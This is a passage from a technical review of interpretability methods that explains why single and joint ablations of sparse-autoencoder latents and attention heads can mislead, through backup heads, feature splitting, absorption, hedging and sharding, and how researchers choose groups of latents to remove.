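A perfectly dormant backup is invisible to any test of single components in the intact model. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 after their removal, and let the output be

$$y = q + (1-q)\,b$$

When $q = 1$, the output is 1 whatever the value of $b$. Ablating $b$ has no effect, and the slope along it is zero, as for a component that the network never uses. When $q = 0$, the output is $b$, so ablating $b$ removes the whole output. Gong and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that activations, slopes and single ablations from the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

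Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures every candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set $S$. The score of candidate $u$ is the growth in its effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = E\bigl(z_S - z_{S \cup u}\bigr) - E\bigl(z_\varnothing - z_u\bigr)$$

Here $z$ is the list of logits after removing the components in the subscript, and $z_\varnothing$ is the list from the intact model. The function $E$ turns a list of logit changes $v$ into a single size:

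$$E(v) = \sum_w p(w)\,(v_w - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_w p(w)\,v_w$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability the intact model gives to word $w$, and the method averages the result over prompts. $E$ is zero if every logit changes by the same amount, as it should be, because such a change doesn't affect the probabilities. The method subtracts the effect in the intact model so that a component doesn't score highly just because it was already important.

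When $S$ is removed, the change in candidate $u$'s effect on each logit equals the sum of all $u$'s interactions with members of $S$. If $S$ contains $s$ and $t$, for example, this sum is $I_{us} + I_{ut} + I_{ust}$. Removing $S$ jointly therefore captures interactions of every order without measuring each one separately. For the 141 heads outside the primary set, this method takes 283 ablation runs on the test prompts, whereas measuring only the pairwise interactions takes 567.

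The team then checked how highly each method ranked the eight known backups. They used the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method on the intact model and 0.603 for single ablation. Measuring effects only after removing the primary heads scored 0.758, so much of the gain comes from comparing effects before and after the removal. When the team instead removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage, recovery fell to about 0.40, which shows that the method depends on removing the right heads, not just on disturbing the model.

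Only four of the top eight heads were known backups. A much simpler method, which ranks heads by how strongly their activity correlates with that of the primary heads, scored 0.93 without removing any heads. In a further test, however, the heads it selected were a worse match for the known backups, because removing them along with the primary heads had a less similar effect on the output.

The evidence from other behaviours and models is weaker. Across twelve tests with four kinds of primary heads, the score's rank correlation with measured repair averaged only 0.12, although it was positive in eleven. In eight other models, removing the heads the method selected did more damage than removing random heads, but the best attribution method performed equally well on average. The method also requires the researcher to know the primary set in advance.

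The most promising result for sparse dictionaries may come from a variant that needs less compute. Gong and colleagues computed ordinary attributions before and after removing the primary heads, then ranked the other heads by the difference. This ranking scored 0.911, compared with 0.650 for the same attributions in the intact model alone. Because attribution can score thousands of latents at once, the variant could make it practical to search for backup latents, but the team tested it only on heads.

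### Subadditive effects in a single-cell model

Evidence on latents suggests a different conclusion. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed latents singly, in pairs and in threes from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. Its tokens are genes instead of words. Each of the eight triplets contained one latent from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven triplets, all three latents had labels from the same biological pathway. Kendiukhov ran all seven possible ablations of each triplet on 200 cells and measured how the latents in layer 17 changed.

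The results are ratios of the joint effect to the summed single effects:

$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

Here $d$ is Cohen's $d$, an average change divided by a standard deviation. The ratio was about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets from one pathway. Of 5,000 measurements on individual target latents, 4,703 were subadditive and seven were superadditive. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant, with many latents carrying copies of the same information.

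Pure backups would give the opposite result, a joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects, because each single effect would be 0 and the joint effect would be 1. A backup also becomes more important once the other latents are gone, but in Geneformer the third latent had very little effect after the first two had been removed, with a median between 0.006 and 0.184 across triplets. Mutual dependence fits this better. Removing any one latent eliminates the whole effect, so later removals change nothing, and the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects is 0.5 for pairs and 0.33 for triplets.

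The latents in a triplet come from different layers, so they may also act in series. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found such chains in Geneformer. Ablating a DNA-damage latent in layer 0 lowered another in layer 5 ($d = -3.84$). Ablating the layer-5 latent lowered a cell-division latent in layer 17 ($d = -2.66$), as did ablating the layer-0 latent ($d = -2.30$). If removing both had no more effect than removing the layer-5 latent alone, the ratio would be $2.66 / (2.30 + 2.66) = 0.54$. In the same study, 80% of the strong effects were decreases in later latents. Kendiukhov takes this as a sign that latents mostly carry necessary rather than redundant information, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion drawn from the triplets.

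The choice of output may also contribute. A target latent's activation can't fall below zero, so if it is 1 and removing either of two other latents silences it, removing both still lowers it by only 1.

The ratio can also indicate subadditivity where there is no interaction. Its denominator adds up the absolute values of the single effects, so effects with opposite signs lower the ratio. In the cancellation case, the joint effect is 0 and the absolute single effects add up to 2, so the ratio is 0 even though the effects are additive. Opposite signs are plausible in Geneformer, where about a fifth of the strong effects in the chain study were increases.

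Dividing by a standard deviation may matter even more. One version of Cohen's $d$ divides the mean change by the standard deviation of that change across cells. Suppose that removing any one of three latents lowers a target by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that these changes vary independently and add up exactly. Each latent then has a $d$ of size 1. Removing two lowers the target by 2, but the standard deviation rises to $\sqrt{2}$, so $d$ is 1.41 and its ratio to the sum of the two separate values is 0.71. Removing three gives a $d$ of 1.73 and a ratio of 0.58. These ratios are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. If Kendiukhov used this version of $d$, independent latents with no interaction could produce the main result. Dividing by the standard deviation of the activations instead would mostly avoid the problem.

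Strong superadditivity was rare in the experiment by this measure, which is some evidence against pure backups among the chosen latents. Measuring signed changes in raw activation would give clearer evidence. A further test could remove the earliest latent in each triplet while holding the later ones at their original values, to measure how much of its effect passes through them.

### Many small effects below a threshold

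The aircraft classifier described earlier is probably closer to the threshold case. Suppressing any one of its eight selected latents changed no predictions. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, suppressing a latent across the whole image lowered the correct class's logit by 0.098 on average and its margin over the nearest other class by 0.113. Suppressing random latents changed both by 0.001 or less. Suppressing the strongest of the eight, which fires around the wings and engines of Boeing 747s, lowered the margin by 0.352. The latents contribute to the correct answer, but much less than is needed to change the prediction.

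Blurring the image around the patch where a latent fired most strongly had a far larger effect. It lowered the margin by 4.9 and changed the prediction in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for blurring a random area of the same size. If the latents' effects simply add up, removing about 43 latents of average strength would lower the margin by the same amount.

Self-repair is an unlikely explanation here because the edit comes after the last main stage of the network. Only an averaging step and the classifier follow, so little is left that could respond. But other latents in the same layer can still carry evidence for the same aircraft. The paper acknowledges that zeroing one latent may underestimate the role of a broader concept and suggests ablating groups of related latents. Measuring the margin in such a test would show whether the effects add up, which the flip rate could not.

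### Steering instead of ablating

Some researchers turn to steering when ablating a single feature has little effect. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents the speaker, whether that is its default assistant, a role-play persona or a character in a story. In a preliminary check, they found that ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was connected with.

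Removing a single latent may have little effect for two reasons. Several latents may carry the same feature, for instance because the dictionary has split it, so removing one leaves the others in place. The model can also attend to the same information at more than one token, so it can recover from one position what the researcher removed at another. Steering doesn't require finding every latent and position that carries the feature, because it adds a strong signal instead of removing one of several weaker ones.

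The team added or subtracted a latent's decoder direction at every token, scaled by twice the latent's peak activation. They generated 72 responses per latent, in six groups of 12, one group for each combination of prompt type and steering direction. Another language model then described the effect. A latent passed if at least two groups each had 10 or more responses that showed the effect.

This is a weak test of whether a particular latent matters. When Danilov and colleagues steered with random directions of similar strength, 72% of the directions passed in layer 9, 60% in layer 17 and 40% in layer 22. The type of effect better distinguished the selected latents from random directions. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had no clear, consistent effect across prompts, compared with 21% to 26% of the selected latents. Some of the latents also made personas behave like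 the default assistant, which none of the random directions did.

Even a specific steering effect doesn't show that the model was relying on the latent, because the edit, like the strong clamps described earlier, is much larger than the latent's normal contribution. Steering also doesn't show how many other latents carry the same feature. The team found that two latents in layer 9 helped switch the model between speaking as an immersed character and as a detached assistant, and that steering both negatively had the strongest effect. To show that the latents interact, they would have to compare this effect with the sum of the separate effects, which is difficult when the result is a description of generated text.

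Positive steering, like restoration, can miss latents that only work together. If either of two latents can produce a behaviour that is currently absent, adding one of them will produce it. If the behaviour requires both, as in $y = ab$, steering one while the other is at zero does nothing. Steering can also miss backups when the behaviour is already present. With $y = \min(1,\, a+b)$ and $a = b = 1$, raising $a$ leaves the output at 1. Subtracting twice $a$'s activation sets it to −1 and lowers the output to 0, but only because the edit also cancels $b$'s contribution.

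## How correlated features distort the result

The examples so far were about how the network uses the latents, but correlations between features can also affect what each latent comes to represent during training. Features that tend to occur together can be divided among several latents or mixed within one. An ablation can then measure a latent's effect exactly and still mislead a researcher about the feature in its label.

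### Three kinds of correlation

Two latents can be correlated because they fire together, because their decoder directions overlap, or because they have similar effects on the output. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a separate similarity for each:

- **Activation similarity** is $\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k] \,/ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}$. It equals 1 if the two activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents never fire on the same token.
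- **Decoder similarity** is $d_j \cdot d_k$ for directions of length 1.
- **Causal similarity** compares the changes in output that the two ablations cause on the same inputs, again as a cosine.

When two latents fire together, ablating one subtracts its contribution and leaves the other's in place, so firing together doesn't by itself distort a single ablation. But it allows the second latent to compensate for the first, and it distorts estimates based on activation data.

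Overlapping decoder directions can distort an ablation result when the latents also fire on the same token. Suppose that two latents have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ and activations of 1, so their contributions add up to $(1.8, 0.6)$. Suppose also that the output is the first entry of this vector, capped at 0.8. Removing the first latent doesn't change the output, because the second latent still contributes 0.8 to the first entry.

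Latents can also have the same effect even when their decoder directions don't overlap. The two latents in the previous section's backup case could have perpendicular directions, so comparing those directions would not reveal that one latent can replace the other.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder and activation similarity don't constrain each other. Two latents can have the same decoder direction but never fire together, or have perpendicular directions but always fire together. If the later layers were linear, causal similarity would equal activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after those layers transformed them. Two latents that never fire together would therefore have a causal similarity of zero, even if their decoder vectors were identical.

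### Omitted variables

Guo and colleagues give a minimal example of how features that fire together can produce a misleading result. The activation vector has two entries that are always equal, $H = (X, X)$, and the output equals the second entry. A linear probe on the first entry has a slope of $\mathrm{cov}(X, X) / \mathrm{var}(X) = 1$, so it predicts that raising the first entry by 1 will raise the output by 1. But an intervention that raises only the first entry has no effect, because the output depends only on the second. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias.

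In general, let $u$ be the edit, $v$ the change in the whole vector that accompanies it in the data, and $g$ the average gradient of the output. The resulting error is

$$(v - u) \cdot g$$

Here $v = (1, 1)$, $u = (1, 0)$ and $g = (0, 1)$, which gives an error of 1. If the researcher raises both entries together, $u$ equals $v$ and the error is 0. A probe on one latent can therefore correctly predict the joint effect of the latent and everything that varies with it, but still be wrong about the effect of that latent alone.

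Guo and colleagues measured this term in four language models, using latents picked by a statistical importance test. Its median size was between 41% and 59% of the probe's slope, depending on the model. The term also covers token positions that the probe doesn't read, so correlated latents don't account for all of it. The difference between the slope fitted across prompts and the model's average local sensitivity added an error of similar or greater size. The true first-order effect was typically only 3% to 5% of the probe's slope.

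In the two-entry example, the intervention gives the right answer because the network doesn't use the first entry. The distortions below are harder to notice because the ablation measures the latent's effect accurately but not the feature's.

### Splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary uses several latents for a feature that a smaller dictionary represents with one. Suppose a parent latent in the smaller dictionary fires on 100 tokens in a sample of 10,000, and ablating it lowers the log-probability of the next word by 0.5 on each of them. Its average effect over the dataset is 0.005. In the larger dictionary, five children with the same decoder direction each fire on 20 of those tokens. Each child has an average effect of 0.001, a fifth of the parent's, but its effect per firing is still 0.5.

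If the researcher keeps only latents with an average effect above 0.002, they keep the parent but discard all five children, although the network is the same. Averaging over only the tokens where a latent fires avoids this problem. Ablating the five children together also avoids it, and recovers the full 0.005 as long as removing one child doesn't change the effects of the others at different tokens.

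Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a clear case of a split feature in a Gemma Scope dictionary for the first layer of Gemma-2-2B. One latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect such splits, the team trained a probe on the best single latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raised the probe's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. They found more splits in sparser dictionaries.

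Splitting can continue indefinitely if a feature has more than one dimension. Suppose a feature has length 1 and can point in any direction between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. With one active latent per token, a dictionary needs 8 latents to keep the reconstruction error below 0.1 and 79 to keep it below 0.01. With two active latents, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are enough for a perfect reconstruction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Ablating one of the 79 latents removes the feature only for a narrow range of directions, so its average effect over the dataset will be tiny.

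A dictionary can also merge features that often occur together into one latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a dictionary can use one active latent instead of two by learning "red triangle" rather than "red" and "triangle". Ablating that latent removes both properties at once, so the effect of the ablation can't be assigned to either.

### Absorption

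In absorption, a specific latent represents a general feature on some tokens, in place of the general latent. Every "short" token starts with S, so the two features form a hierarchy. Let "starts with S" have the direction $(1, 0)$ and the rest of the meaning of "short" the direction $(0, 1)$, so that the token's vector is $(1, 1)$. Two separate latents would need an activation of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent with direction $(0.71, 0.71)$ can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of 1.41. The training penalty on activations therefore favours the single latent, and the general latent does not activate on "short".

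Ablating the "starts with S" latent has the expected effect on "sun" or "sand" but no effect on "short", where the latent contributes nothing. Ablating the "short" latent removes $(1, 1)$, so the effect attributed to a latent labelled as a single word also includes the effect of the spelling information. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent may be an early example, since it did not fire on some instances of the prefix "al-" where another latent did.

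Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned each one perfectly. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the child was present. The decoder direction of the child's latent became a mixture of the two features.

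They also tested a real case in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 is a fairly good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires there instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount along the probe's direction.

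The team gave the model a prompt with two solved examples, followed by a word and a request for its first letter. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. For the word "short", ablating latent 1085 had a much larger effect than ablating any other latent. They then removed the latent's component along the probe's direction and repeated the ablation. The effect almost disappeared, which is good evidence that the model used the latent's spelling component and not its other content.

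To measure how common absorption is, the team extended this test to all 26 letters:

1. Find the main latent for the letter, or several if the feature has split.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires, up to 200 per letter.
3. Use integrated gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on those tokens.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent whose removal hurts the correct answer most has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.
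5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The true rate is probably higher, because the test misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* shows that weak firing can occur when the strengths of the two features vary relative to each other. It also finds absorption when the features usually, but not always, occur together, if the sparsity penalty is strong enough. The test doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the spelling information to the end of the prompt.

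### Does the newer absorption score over-report?

SAEBench now uses a score that doesn't require ablation. It splits the activation vector's component along the concept's direction $p$ into each latent's contribution, $f_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$, and checks whether a latent other than the main one supplies a dominant share. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes this score as the fraction of a concept's cases that the main latent misses and other latents cover. If the concept appears on ten tokens, and the main latent fires on seven while others cover the remaining three, the score is 30%.

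The drawback is that a latent can contribute to a direction even if the network doesn't use that contribution. Jakub Dvořák, in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, compared the two scores on whether a word starts with a capital letter, a property outside the usual spelling task. The projection score was 0.12, versus 0.03 for random directions. The ablation score was zero, with no absorption on any of the 727 candidate tokens in Gemma-2-2B or the 273 in Gemma-2-9B.

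Dvořák ruled out some simple explanations. Gemma-2-9B answered the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time, so the model could do the task. The ablation score for spelling in the same layer was 0.045, so the test could detect absorption there. The spelling score was still above zero after he made the spelling task hard enough that the model was about as accurate on it as on capitalisation.

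This result comes from one researcher and covers one property, one family of models and one type of SAE. The confidence intervals for the capitalisation score (0.077 to 0.191) and the random directions (0.014 to 0.081) overlap slightly. The ablation score also requires a single dominant latent, so it would be zero if several latents shared the property. Dvořák considers such sharing plausible for something as common as capitalisation. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that the main latent carries the whole feature, but it does suggest that a high projection score alone is weak evidence that the network relies on a particular substitute.

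### Hedging

Absorption happens when the dictionary has room for both features. If it has room for only one, that feature's latent can become a mixture of the two, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call hedging (*Feature Hedging*, 2025). In one toy experiment, an SAE had a single latent to represent two features. Feature 1 was present on 25% of inputs, and feature 2 was present on a fifth of those and no others. The latent learned mostly feature 1 but also some of feature 2. Its cosine similarity with feature 2 was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with feature 1.

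The cause is the reconstruction error. Leaving aside the constant and the sparsity penalty, a latent that points exactly along feature 1 has an average squared error of 0.05, because it misses feature 2 on 5% of inputs. Tilting its direction to $(0.97, 0.23)$ lowers the error to 0.038. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the tilt, since the tilted latent fires no more often than the untilted one. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent learned a negative amount of feature 2.

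Suppose a hedged latent has the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, or 0.8 of feature 1 and 0.6 of feature 2, and its encoder uses the same direction. A researcher labels the latent as feature 1. The output equals the second entry of the vector, so it depends only on feature 2.

| Features present | Original vector | Latent's contribution | Vector after ablation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, strength 5 | (5, 5) | (5.6, 4.2) | (−0.6, 0.8) | −4.2 |
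| Feature 1 only, strength 5 | (5, 0) | (3.2, 2.4) | (1.8, −2.4) | −2.4 |

In the first row, the ablation attributes to feature 1 an effect that comes entirely from feature 2. In the second row, feature 2 is absent, but the latent's contribution still includes 2.4 units of it, which the error term had cancelled. Removing the latent leaves that part of the error term behind, so the output changes even though the network was using neither feature 1 nor the latent.

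Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in real dictionaries by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They compared the result with the same SAE trained further without the extra latents, and corrected for the overlap expected with random directions. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much more severe in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer latents. It fell as the dictionaries grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents.

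In a separate test, they added a single latent, which came to represent CSS files linked from web pages. The old latent that lost most of this component responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. Before the change, ablating the "rel" latent would also have removed some of the CSS information.

### Sharding

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe another pattern, called feature sharding, in which several latents write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. For example, a dictionary could represent colour with one latent that fires in some grammatical roles and another that fires in the rest. Ordinary splitting often produces latents for recognisable subtypes, such as capital and lowercase letters. In sharding, the contexts may be unrelated to the feature, so a researcher who finds one latent has little reason to look for the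 others.

The main example is a pair of latents from an SAE with about 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions have a similarity of only 0.21. In the sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times.

Zhang and Wang tested whether the two directions have the same effect by adding vectors of equal length in each direction at tokens where neither latent was active. Across 18 prompts, they measured the logit of one chosen word, "aim". The first direction raised it by 0.56 on average and the second by 0.61, and the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

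A comparison on ordinary text would give a very different result. If all activations were equally strong, the pair's activation similarity would be $7/\sqrt{316 \times 57} \approx 0.05$, and if the later layers were linear, their causal similarity couldn't be higher than that. Ablating the "the" latent shows what the shared direction does after "the", but not what it does after possessives. The experiment tests only one pair in detail, on one output word, so it doesn't show how often latents with similar directions have such similar effects.

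In a broader analysis of latents with similar decoder directions, 21.5% of pairs fired on largely separate tokens, as sharding predicts. In another 15.3%, one latent's tokens lay mostly within the other's. In the median SAE, the top quarter of latents by total activation had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent. A researcher who tests the most active latents is therefore more likely to pick ones that share a direction with others.

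### Dense structure spread over sparse latents

All these distortions involve a modest number of latents. Some information may be spread so widely that removing hundreds of latents leaves much of it in place. One sign of this is dense latents, which fire on more than 10% or even 50% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that they represent real features, including a token's position in the text, rather than artefacts of training.

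In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (2026), Deng, Jin and colleagues tested whether such information belongs in a sparse dictionary at all. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B alongside a small linear component that could carry 24 dimensions of the activation vector with no sparsity requirement. Adding this component reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. They call the 24 dimensions a computational scaffold.

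| What the team removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| The 24-dimensional scaffold | Next-token loss rises 7.5×; topic classification falls from 98.7% to chance |
| The 24 directions with the most variance | Next-token loss rises 2.8× |
| 787 latents most aligned with the scaffold | Next-token loss rises 2.9× |
| 2,048 latents aligned with topics | Topic classification barely changes |

The last row shows the most striking result for joint ablation. A 24-dimensional edit shows that the layer carries the topic, but a researcher who removed over 2,000 topic latents and saw no change might conclude that it doesn't. Deng and colleagues conclude that sparse dictionaries encode the scaffold redundantly, with many latents each carrying some of it. The error term could also hold part of it.

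The loss figures are harder to interpret. The scaffold and the 24 highest-variance directions are almost identical geometrically, yet removing the scaffold does far more damage. It multiplies the loss by 7.5, which probably puts it above 12.5, the approximate loss from guessing evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 vocabulary items. If so, removing the scaffold makes the model assign high probability to wrong tokens as well as lose information, so part of the damage may come from disrupting later computation. The topic result is less open to this objection, because accuracy can't fall much below chance from losing information alone.

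### Remedies

A wider dictionary has less hedging but more absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that many of the additional latents are only more selective versions of existing ones. Allowing more active latents per token reduces absorption, but the main latents for each letter then fire on more words that don't start with that letter.

Nested dictionaries, known as matryoshka SAEs, are designed to keep general latents intact. They are trained to reconstruct the vector from the first 128 latents alone, for example, but also from the first 512, and so on. If a general latent in the first group doesn't fire on "short" because a specific latent in a later group covers it, the first group's error increases. But the first group is a very narrow dictionary, so it is prone to hedging.

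In the hedging study, Chanin and colleagues balanced absorption against hedging by giving the inner groups less weight. Absorption makes the general latent's encoder respond negatively to the specific feature, while hedging makes it respond positively, so the right weight can cancel the two. This worked almost perfectly in a toy model. In Gemma-2-2B, they used five nested groups and gave each 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting SAE did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard nested one on several tests, including one that ablates the latents linked to a class and checks whether the intended classifier is affected. On a closely related test, which removes a misleading cue while trying to keep the useful information, SAEs with more weight on the inner groups did better, and the team couldn't explain why. A single set of weights also can't balance every pair of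 features.

*ReSAE* (2026) found a similar disagreement between tests with a different training method for SAEs on several layers. In Pythia-1.4B, the new latents were better for classification (87.9% accuracy from five latents at the sparsest setting, compared with 84.9% for standard SAEs) and in the test that targets a single class. But standard SAEs usually did better at removing a misleading cue, particularly when the test removed many latents. The paper concludes that ablating the new latents jointly can delete useful information too.

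Supervised training can concentrate a chosen concept in one latent. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) did this for the image generator Stable Diffusion. They first trained an ordinary SAE and assigned each concept, such as "bears", to the latent that responded to it most specifically. Further training rewarded that latent for firing when the concept was present and penalised correlations between latents assigned to different groups of concepts, such as objects and styles. To erase a concept, they multiplied its latent's activation by a negative number.

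This improved object removal by 9.22% over the previous best SAE method, and by 28.4% when removing nine objects in sequence. It also cut the search for good settings by almost 97%, because there was no need to test combinations of latents. But the method requires labels, so it can't discover features that nobody thought to look for. As with the negative clamps described earlier, successful erasure doesn't show that the latent carried the whole concept, because nothing in the training directly prevents unassigned latents from carrying some of it.

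Joint ablation needs no new dictionary, but it helps with some distortions more than others. For splitting and sharding, removing all the latents that share a feature recovers its full effect, provided the researcher can find them. Similar decoder directions are one clue, but they don't guarantee similar effects. For absorption, the group has to include the word-specific latents, such as those for "short", "sun" and "sand", but removing them outright deletes much more than the words' first letter. A researcher could instead subtract only the part of each latent's contribution that lies along a probe's direction, the component that Chanin and colleagues isolated in latent 1085. Joint ablation doesn't separate two features mixed in a hedged latent, because every edit to that latent changes both.

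## Choosing which features to remove together

Since nobody can test every combination of latents, researchers choose a group by a rule, and each rule has its own cost and typical error:

| Rule | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Shared label | A person or language model reads examples for every latent | Misses latents with vague or wrong labels |
| Similar decoder directions | One dot product per pair | Misses latents with the same effect but different directions |
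| Firing together | Activation counts over a large sample of text | Misses parts of a split feature, and includes separate features that often co-occur |
| Highest attribution | One forward and one backward pass per prompt | Misses backups |
| Largest probe weights | Training a probe, then one dot product per latent | Includes latents that rarely fire or that the network doesn't use |
| Learned sparse mask | An optimisation over all latents | Overfits, or keeps only one of several interchangeable latents |
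| Grouping by hand | Considerable expert time per prompt | Depends on one person's judgement and may not transfer to other prompts |

Grouping latents by label, decoder direction or joint firing does not use the network's output. A group chosen this way can include backups, which have no effect when removed alone, but also latents that the network never uses. Joint firing is particularly poor at identifying split features. The latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L" described earlier represent the same letter, but no token starts with both, so a rule that counts joint firings would never group them.

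### Supernodes

In circuit tracing, researchers group latents by hand. A graph for a single prompt often contains hundreds of latents even after automatic pruning, so Ameisen and colleagues merge latents with similar roles into "supernodes". One of their prompts gives the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the start of its acronym, and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters on this prompt, and all three latents support the same later latents, so the team treats them as one unit.

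The criterion for grouping latents varies with the prompt. They may fire in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar connections in the graph. The team generally wants the members of a supernode to promote each other and to push later latents in the same direction, which makes their effects less likely to cancel in a joint ablation. They tried clustering latents automatically by decoder direction and by the graph's connections, but no automated method produced all the groupings they needed.

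A supernode that suits one prompt may not suit another. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all twelve. To stop the model from saying "during", a researcher would need to remove different groups for different prompts or a larger group that covered them all. A supernode's members can also have unrelated roles in other contexts. For example, the supernode for Michael Jordan includes a latent that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name.

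To test a supernode (a group of related features), the researchers flipped the sign of every member's activation. Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model answered "basketball" with 65% confidence. Suppressing either the Michael Jordan supernode or the "sport" supernode had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" but a smaller effect on the other supernode, which supports the two parallel paths shown in the graph. But the researchers had seen how each feature connects to the answer before they chose the groups, and they ran the test on the same prompt. The result doesn't show that the groups would work on other prompts, or that another researcher would have chosen the same ones.

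### SHIFT: a person picks the latents

Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), a method from Marks and colleagues, combines attribution with human judgement. It aims to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue when the training data contain no examples that separate the cue from the right answer. In their test, a classifier has to tell professors from nurses by reading short biographies. All the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women, so it could succeed by recognising gender alone. The method has four steps:

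1. Train a linear classifier on the language model's activations for the biased biographies.
2. Use attribution to find the latents with the largest effects on the classifier's output.
3. Have a person inspect these latents and mark those that are irrelevant to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example.
4. Set the marked latents to zero and test the classifier on balanced biographies, which include male nurses and female professors.

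The table shows the results on balanced biographies, in percent. Gender accuracy is how well the classifier's answers predict gender, so 50 is ideal. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
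| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matches a classifier trained on balanced data, even though its training data included no male nurses. Ablating the latents a person chose also gave better results on the worst group than ablating latents chosen automatically using gender labels. This is evidence that people's labels for latents can be accurate enough to guide a joint ablation, though it comes from one pair of professions and an easily recognised cue.

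### Automating the choice

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a test of dictionaries. If a dictionary has separate latents for gender and profession, removing the gender latents should fix the classifier without damaging it. They rank latents by

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot w)\,\bigl(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-}\bigr)$$

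where $w$ is the weight vector of a linear probe for the concept, and $\bar f_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar f_i^{\,-}$ are the latent's average activations on texts with and without the concept. A latent with $d_i \cdot w = 0.5$ that averages 3 on women's biographies and 1 on men's scores 1. Another with $d_i \cdot w = 0.9$ that averages 4 on both scores 0, because removing it would shift the probe's output equally for everyone.

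The probe is linear and acts directly on the edited layer, so removing latent $i$ narrows the gap between the probe's average outputs for the two kinds of text by exactly $I_i$. The effects of removing several latents on the probe's output also add up exactly, so any interaction in these tests comes from the threshold used to compute accuracy.

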